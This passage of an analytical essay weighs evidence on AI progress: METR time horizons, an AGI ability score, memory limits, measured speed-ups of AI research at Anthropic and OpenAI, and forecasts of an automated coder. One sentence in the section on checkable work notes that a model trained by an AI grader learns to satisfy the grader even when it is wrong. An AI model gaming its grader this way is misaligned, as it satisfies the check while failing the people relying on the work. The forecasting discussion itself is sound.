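| Horizon at OpenAI | Doubling time | Working month |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, at METR's rate since 2023 | 131 days | January 2029 |
| 50%, at its own rate from March to October | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80%, at METR's rate since 2023 | 131 days | early 2030 |
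| 80%, at its own rate from March to October | 19 months | 2041 |

The two readings differ by a few months at 50% and by more than a decade at 80%. But the 2041 date is almost worthless as a forecast, because seven months of data can't support it. Reducing one October success rate from 35% to 33%, as before, would move it to 2032, which the data can't support either.

The evidence currently somewhat favours a constant delay between test results and real work when forecasting when agents will sometimes complete a long piece of work, but it leans towards a widening gap when forecasting when a company can rely on them. A forecaster who needs agents to work unsupervised should therefore not just take the benchmark trend at a 50% success rate and subtract a year or two of progress.

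Companies already have the data that could decide between these readings. They could save a sample of real requests, with the files and tools as they were at the time, and give the same sample to each new model. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the trend. The sample should include work that researchers chose not to delegate, since agents may fail at most of it. People who know the systems should estimate how long each task would take a person. If success on these fixed tasks rose as fast as the benchmark trend predicts at both the 50% and 80% success rates, the delay would be constant.

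A second useful measure is the share of a whole job that agents can do. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of the tasks in AI research and development, modelled on O*NET, the American database of occupations, so that researchers can track what fraction AI automates. OpenAI used the list in September to classify what its agents do. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. A success rate calculated only from the tasks researchers hand over would not reveal this.

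The evidence partly supports the forecast that agents in AI companies will complete most two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by mid-2027. The measure is direct, and the forecast period is no longer than the period the data cover, but nobody has yet tested an extrapolation of this series against later results. The evidence is weak for any forecast of when agents could reliably do a month of real work, because the record is far too short and the changing mix of tasks makes even the current rate of progress uncertain.

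## From coding and mathematics to all cognitive work: the step to AGI

AGI requires AI to match top experts in virtually all cognitive work, but nearly all the trends so far describe software, mathematics and AI research. METR notes that existing benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In other fields, AI might improve at the same rate from a lower starting point, improve more slowly, or need a method nobody has invented yet.

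### Why checkable work improves fastest

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress, works best when a computer can check the answer. For many mathematics problems, a computer can do this in seconds at almost no cost. A business strategy may take two years to succeed or fail, and nobody can then be sure whether the strategy or the market was responsible.

The model also has to succeed sometimes, or training has nothing to reinforce. Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason training models to reason did not seem to work before 2023. Success is also rare on long tasks when each step is unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12% of 20-step tasks, but at 99% it completes 82%. An ability can therefore seem to be missing until shortly before it becomes useful.

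In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the improvement in coding to conventional software around the models, such as programs that run and verify code. He expects such software to help less where results can't be formally checked. In May 2026, he guessed that Claude Mythos would complete fewer than 20% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps fewer than 10%. Scores just below 10% or 20% would still be about four or eight times the best score from October 2025, so his forecast is consistent with rapid progress from a low base.

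Some skills carry over from coding and mathematics to other work. Todd reports that OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it for that. Developers can also have AI grade answers that no program can check, such as strategies, because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. But a model trained this way learns to satisfy the grader, even when the grader is wrong.

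### Time horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across fields using nine existing benchmarks. It combined published AI scores with measurements or estimates of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new tests. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

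| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer like a human user | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

Computer use is the best evidence that other fields improve at the same rate from a lower starting point. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months if each doubling takes four months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Models have since improved at working from images of a screen. Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon in early 2025, according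 to Todd, but by October 2026 Claude Fable 5 had finished one of the games in 50 hours using only visual data, about as fast as a person. That fits a two-year delay, though it is only one game.

Todd thinks a model that can do year-long coding tasks could probably do less well-defined knowledge work that takes days or weeks. A working year is 50 times as long as a working week, so this gap is about the same size as the one METR found for computer use.

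Self-driving shows that the rate of improvement can also differ between skills. Suppose AI's horizon for some skill is a thousand times shorter than its horizon for software. Reaching today's software level would take ten doublings. That is three years and four months if the horizon doubles every four months, but almost 17 years at the self-driving rate. Since AGI has to do virtually everything, its date depends on the slowest essential skills, and an average across fields is a poor guide to those.

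METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its choice of fields limits what this can show. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones. Researchers may also tend to create benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Computer use was the only field with a very short horizon, so METR can't say whether the weakest fields usually catch up or stagnate.

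For some skills, a time horizon doesn't measure difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The drop is small because a question about a long video may require only a few moments of it. METR extrapolated from these scores that the model would still succeed half the time on videos of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean that it could follow a story that long.

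### Scoring the distance to AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests mental abilities instead of work tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a lower standard than matching top experts in every field. The ten abilities it tests come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

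| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

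Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep what one has recently learned, such as the plot of a story or a user's correction. It is the only ability for which both models scored zero. Scores for memory retrieval also remained low because GPT-5 still often stated false information as fact.

The two totals are 29 months apart, and a straight line through them reaches 95% in September 2028. An exponential curve reaches 95% in April 2027, and an S-curve that levels off at 100% reaches it around September 2030. With only two points, all three fit the data perfectly. Extending a separate line for each ability gives a different result, because GPT-5 gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of its 43 missing points. If those three stayed flat, the total could not exceed 77%.

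In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a third score would help establish a trend. Google DeepMind has proposed another set of tests (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The proposal divides general intelligence into ten faculties, also drawing on psychology, and describes how to compare AI with people on each. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to build the tests because researchers lack good ones, so this framework does not provide a trend yet either.

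More scores would not settle how to combine the abilities into one total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, objects that the psychometric approach lets the evaluator choose the weights and the rule for combining scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe deficit in one ability impairs the whole, and compares models under different ways of averaging. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that a system could score 90% on their own measure and still be severely limited because it could not form lasting memories.

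### Learning and remembering on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a task, an agent can use its context, the text it can process at once, and it can write notes to reread later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a workaround that hides the model's inability to keep learning. The workaround is expensive, and they expect it to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated information.

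Longer time horizons do not necessarily mean better memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that the number of steps in a task, the size of the context and the persistence of information between sessions can vary independently. For example, an agent can complete a long task with a short context by repeatedly summarising its work, and a model with a very large context can still start a new session without any information from the last one.

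Simply giving agents a scratchpad for notes may not make them more reliable on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on such tasks with and without one. The scratchpad did not make any of them more reliable, because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context. The experiment tested one simple design, so a better one might still work.

Even without lasting memory, coding agents have progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about a working week. But METR's tasks require no knowledge from earlier work. However capable it becomes, an agent that retains nothing will always be in the same position on a real project as the contractors in METR's experiment, who took far longer than the software's maintainers.

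Learning from a few examples has improved much faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the benchmark's unfamiliar games. Within months, GPT-6 Astra did far better. This is good evidence that models can learn something new within a session, but it doesn't show that they can retain it afterwards. Games also give much quicker and clearer feedback than most jobs do.

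In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott say they think lasting memory is the only gap in the AGI score that requires a breakthrough. They expect that breakthrough to be about as large as the invention of reasoning models, and smaller than the transformer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned one idea, which is to update a model's parameters while it works. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI score, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He based these forecasts on his judgement of each gap, and there is no trend for the memory breakthrough to check them against.

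Todd leaves open whether AI needs such a breakthrough, since larger models with longer contexts might be good enough. This is plausible for projects that fit into a few weeks of notes, but less so for the work of a manager whose value comes from years of dealing with the same colleagues and customers, much of which nobody has written down.

### Judgement without an answer key

The evidence on judgement is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Todd cites a New York Times test from March 2026 in which most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists. He also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who in January 2026 dismissed most of an AI's output as garbage. By May, Griffin said that agents did in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months. One executive's impression is weak evidence, but it concerns paid work outside software.

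AI has done worse when it had to decide what was worth doing, as in METR's test of designing evaluations and the two research papers that researchers rejected. Readers can tell immediately whether they like a passage, but the value of a research question may become clear only after months of work. Writing passages that readers like therefore doesn't show that AI can choose good research questions.

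### LeCun, Karpathy and the predictions that failed

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that language models would never learn some basic facts about the physical world. For example, if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed this was so obvious that no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never know it. Todd reports that within a few months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this example with some consistency, and that GPT-4 answered it easily.

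LeCun's example failed, but his broader claim about physical understanding is harder to dismiss. Answering a written question about a table is different from seeing that something in a video is physically impossible. Meta's IntPhys 2 tests the second ability, and Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on it as of October 2025. They expect ordinary engineering to improve the scores, while LeCun thinks AI may need more fundamental advances. Todd notes that LeCun now expects AGI within "several years", but someone could expect AGI soon and still think it will require new methods.

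Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a longer list in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that agents lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use computers and did not remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

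Todd and others reply that progress has repeatedly made such lists out of date. The record so far supports this for some abilities but not for others.

| Ability said to be missing | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answering simple physical questions in text | GPT-4 could do it | overtaken |
| Working as a useful coding agent | many engineers relied on agents by early 2026 | overtaken |
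| Working from images of a screen | about human level on one long game | partly overtaken |
| Judging whether a video is physically possible | near chance in late 2025 | open |
| Remembering new information for months | parameters still fixed after training | open |

Most of the abilities that models have acquired can be tested quickly and cheaply, as we would expect from the argument about reinforcement learning. Lasting memory fits this pattern less well, because testing whether an agent has learned from months of work takes longer and costs more. The failed predictions are therefore a biased sample for judging how soon lasting memory will arrive.

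Scaling is also only part of the reason they failed, because today's coding agents needed reinforcement learning and tools as well as bigger models. Todd counts a new source of progress of this kind every one or two years, so it is reasonable to expect another before 2030, but it may not be the one that gives models lasting memory. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was clearly too long for coding agents, but nobody has enough evidence to say whether it is too long for the rest of his list.

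### Could AI research supply the missing abilities?

Some forecasters think the slow fields hardly matter, because AI doesn't need every human ability to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that does all AI research and development without people "recursive AI", and say it could arrive before or after AGI. Todd notes that coding and mathematics, AI's best subjects, have much in common with AI research. If AI learned to do that research first, it could look for a way to give models lasting memory, and many remaining weaknesses might disappear quickly. Trends in management or self-driving would then be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

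This works only if AI can do the research without the abilities it is supposed to discover. A research project can take months, and a scientist has to remember why earlier experiments failed and judge which question to ask next. If agents can't do this, people still have to. Agents might speed up the search for a new method by running the experiments, but its pace would depend on the work left to people. Genewein and colleagues expect the same in the wider economy, where tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks and companies would have more reason to automate them.

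A better learning method might not be enough either. Todd lists the objection that AI may need years of data from real workplaces before it can do many important jobs. A thousand copies of a model in a thousand hospitals could collect a thousand months of experience in one month, if developers had a way to combine what the copies learned. But they still could not learn in that month whether a decision worked out well a year later.

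The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the missing abilities require a method or experience. Researchers can look for a method of storing memories by running experiments on computers, and AI might greatly accelerate that work. Experience of how a particular hospital or company works has to come from that hospital or company. AI research can reduce how much of this experience a model needs but can't replace it entirely. Skipping the general step is therefore most plausible for lasting memory and least plausible for jobs where results arrive slowly and are private.

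The evidence partly supports the forecast that AI will keep improving quickly until 2028 at other computer-based work that can be checked easily and reliably, while remaining some years behind its progress in software. Several fields have shown similar growth, but only one of the fields METR measured had a very short time horizon. The evidence is weak for extending that forecast to work that lacks such checks, or for using these trends to predict a date for AGI. The AGI score has only two data points, and its maximum would indicate the abilities of an educated adult, not those of top experts in every field.

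## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things. A company can report the share of its code that AI writes, how much faster one person codes, how much faster its research proceeds as a whole, or how much faster its models improve. The last measure, the speed-up of capability progress, matters most for the later steps towards superintelligence, and it may increase only a little even when the other three are very large.

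### From faster coding to better models

Suppose coding takes up 40% of researchers' working time and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 70, made up of 10 hours of coding and the same 60 hours of everything else. The researchers get through only about 1.4 times as much work (100 ÷ 70 = 1.43). Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

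Here $f$ is the share of time spent on the activity that gets faster, $s$ is how much faster it gets, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. Even if coding took no time, $S$ could not exceed 1.67.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a simple model of this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, summarises as

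$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, and R&D compute is the computing power used to run experiments. If labour rises 1.43-fold and R&D compute stays the same, software progress becomes 1.22 times as fast.

Models also improve because training runs get bigger, and faster research does not directly speed that up. In the projection by Genewein and colleagues, software accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. If we round that share to half, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes models improve only 1.11 times as fast.

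Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup in one respect, because it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, they can use more of it, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of two. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which is common in economics and the same type as Greenblatt's, allows for this and gives a speedup of $4^{0.4} = 1.74$ instead of 1.43.

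### Code written by AI and research led by AI

Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its shared code base at over 80% in May 2026. The Decoder's headline gave the figure as "over 90%". Such shares depend on which code is counted, and readers of Redwood Research's blog have argued over whether much of it has any value. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If explaining the task and checking the code takes a developer as long as writing it would have, the developer is no faster, even if AI writes 90% of the lines.

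The volume of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried gives a gain of more than 2x (Kwa 2026). The example above, with coding at 40% of the work, shows why. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could not have risen more than 1.67-fold, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means researchers must have found uses for far more code, unless the lines are worth less. With the same 40% share, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a total gain of $8^{0.4} = 2.3$.

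The assumption about quality is doubtful, though. If half the code now merged were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold, and the same formula would give 1.7. Anthropic found Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. A reader of Kwa's note also objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team still finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

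In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a figure for research as well as code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. These shares are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the work Claude leads would otherwise have taken 26% of researchers' time, and supervising it took none, the time freed would allow a speed-up of 1.35x (1 ÷ 0.74). Supervision does take time, but Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be higher or lower.

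OpenAI has reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less, so the size of the increase largely reflects a tiny starting share. The share also measures an input, so OpenAI could double it without getting any more research done.

### Trials, surveys and why self-reports run high

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up one person's coding. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

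Those developers used early-2025 tools, and people who know their code in detail probably gain the least from AI. In METR's follow-up trial with newer tools, developers from the first trial were about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and new recruits were about 1.04 times as fast. But some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Both choices removed cases where AI would have helped a lot, so the true speedup was probably larger.

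Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers, who estimated a gain of 1.4x to 2x, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

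Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. According to a post by wunan, frequent users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x in an earlier system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. In March 2026, 130 employees reported a median gain of 4x with Mythos Preview. By October, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

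| Measurement | Design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | randomised trial of coding tasks | 0.84x |
| METR, successor trial | randomised, with selection effects | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| METR, early 2026 | survey of 349 technical staff | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | survey of 130 employees | 4x |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | informal Slack polls and interviews | about 12x |

The models improved between these measurements, so part of the rise is real. But self-reports tend to overstate the speedup. The first trial shows that people can believe they are faster when they are slower. One likely reason is that prompting a model takes less effort than writing the code, which can make the work feel shorter.

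People may also value the extra work too highly. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a tool that would have taken a researcher ten hours. The researcher may count this as a tenfold gain, although nobody would have spent ten hours on that tool. If the tool is worth two hours of the researcher's work, the gain is twofold.

A researcher whose code is ready in an hour may still wait two days for a colleague to review it or for chips to run the experiment, so the company may speed up less than the researcher does. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, both because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. In an earlier review of a survey at Anthropic, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer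 options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt writes that a literal 4x gain would mean the company would be just as happy without AI if all its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

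### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured how fast the models themselves were improving, which none of these studies did. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, training compute by area, the history of algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and headcount, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

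METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement, but they still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

The most important published estimate is that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR calculated this from the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

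The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. The estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Epoch AI's public index rose only slightly faster in 2026 than its existing trend of 14 points a year.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. METR included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. In spring 2026, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was still too early to tell.

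Outsiders should be able to check this doubling fairly soon. If Anthropic's earlier rate was near 14 points a year on the public index, 1.9 times that rate is about 27, so after a year its best model would be 13 points above the old trend. That gap is well outside the margin of error of Epoch AI's short-term forecast. If Anthropic's next releases stay near the old trend, the doubling was either temporary or specific to Anthropic's own tests.

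METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bigger training runs improve models, but compute growing at a constant percentage rate can explain only steady progress, not a doubling of its pace. METR could check this directly because it had Anthropic's compute figures, which outsiders lack.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, excluding training compute. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is less well supported than the measured slope because it relies partly on interviews and on self-reports that METR itself distrusts. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon become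 more important.

METR lists several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look faster. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the project and is not confident.

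### Most of the evidence is secret

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on that evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and expose commercial secrets. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI contributes.

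His argument is reasonable, but forecasters still cannot check the 80% figure or the assessment of bottlenecks. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The evidence is somewhat more credible because it changed the minds of sceptics, even though nobody else can examine it.

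The redactions also matter because Anthropic's earlier public statements put the speedup lower than its private ones did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

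Anthropic's published estimates rose in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR got 1.9x mainly because it could add newer unreleased models. These are successive estimates of roughly the same change, so the rise from 1.5x to 1.9x is not evidence of a further acceleration within a few weeks.

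A factor of 1.9 instead of 1.5 can have consequences for Anthropic, because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

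### Faster researchers or more experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that this R&D compute explains much of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments worth running, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to run them. He counts that expansion separately and estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%.

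The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how much depends on this. It calculates capability progress from a speed-up of all research labour, assuming that R&D compute stays on its earlier trend and that, as before, software accounts for half of all improvement.

| Research labour | Software progress | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 7.4x | 3.0x | 2.0x |
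| 12x | 3.9x | 2.5x |

Labour would have to become 7.4 times as productive to double capability progress on its own, far more than any trial has found. Even the 12x from the Slack polls would produce a speed-up within METR's range. So METR's central estimate requires either that AI helps researchers much more than trials and most surveys suggest, or that something besides labour productivity also grew.

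More R&D compute could fill the gap. If Anthropic had three times as much as the earlier trend implied, labour would need to be only three times as productive to reach the same doubling. Labour would then account for 55% of the faster software progress. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's result.

But his premise needs better evidence. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's compute spending has grown a little over 4-fold a year on average since 2023. It is growing at about that rate now, so growth in total spending has not sped up. R&D compute could have accelerated only if Anthropic put a larger share of its spending into R&D or got more compute for each dollar, and outsiders can't see whether it did.

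The argument is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the whole acceleration, but only part of it directly. The distinction matters for forecasts because chips are scarce. Software can help every researcher at once, but a company can't keep tripling its share of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also concludes that his result favours rules that limit R&D compute.

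The evidence partly supports the claim that AI has made Anthropic's models improve at least 1.3 times as fast on well-specified tasks. The measurement is direct, but it covers one year and a few models, and most of the supporting evidence is secret. The evidence that AI doubled the rate of improvement is weak, because the estimate depends heavily on the method and nobody has published the R&D compute figures that would separate the two explanations. It is weaker still for other companies, which METR did not examine, and for open-ended research, which the index hardly tests.

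## Estimating when AI could do AI research without people

When METR examined Anthropic, AI mostly assisted human researchers. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones to forecast when AI could replace them. The earlier one is the automated coder, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The later one is the superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. A company with such a system might still get better results by keeping its researchers too.

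Most of the data concern coding, so the group's calculations start there. Its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so any deliberate pause would make the dates later.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

The group's original model used only METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, added two alternatives, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. The values below are Daniel Kokotajlo's where the authors differ.

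| Method | Series | Growth | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's 80% horizon | doubles every 4 months | one working year | nobody knows which horizon is enough |
| Coding uplift | speed-up of software engineers, minus 1 | doubles every 5 months | 20x | present value partly self-reported |
| Revenue | leading company's annualised revenue | 5- to 7-fold a year | a guess | revenue depends on much besides ability |

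### Time horizon and the shape of the curve

Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026, a little less than the 4 hours Naam used for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in 37 months, in about May 2029.

In April, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one and his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the plain calculation, the shorter doubling time reduces the wait from 60 months to 44, and the shorter required horizon reduces it further to 37. The AI Futures Project based the new doubling time mostly on new measurements, but Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

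His own forecast in April was mid-2028, about a year earlier than this calculation gives. One way to get such a date is to let the doublings speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the last, $n$ doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{n}}{1 - 0.9}$$

months. For 9.3 doublings, that is 25 months, or May 2028. However large $n$ gets, the total never exceeds 40 months, so on paper the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029.

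| Assumption | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From 3.1 hours to 2,000 hours | 37 months | 25 months |
| Threshold of 6,000 hours instead | 44 months | 27 months |
| Start at one minute instead | 67 months | 33 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting from a horizon almost 200 times shorter delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by only eight months. The predicted date therefore depends mainly on the assumed acceleration and very little on METR's measurements.

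The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked this kind of curve in a long 2025 critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. The model's developers accepted several points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, based on the gap between released and internal models. They also conceded that a graph they had publicised did not closely represent a typical run of their model, and that they perhaps should not have used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, in their second forecasting method. But they did not give up on faster-than-exponential growth, which Kokotajlo still preferred that December.

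The remaining argument for such growth is that an agent that can plan a one-month project, notice its own mistakes and recover from them needs few new skills for a two-month project, so later doublings might come more easily than earlier ones. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues on these grounds that slightly faster-than-exponential growth over two years is plausible. It also predicts that time horizons will stop being very meaningful beyond one month at 80% reliability, a horizon far below Kokotajlo's threshold.

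The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how much shorter each doubling should be. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, which is about equally consistent with steady acceleration and a one-time change of pace. Until the data can distinguish between the two, a forecaster should calculate the date both ways and treat the one-year gap between the results as uncertainty that better measurements of current models can't remove.

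### Coding uplift

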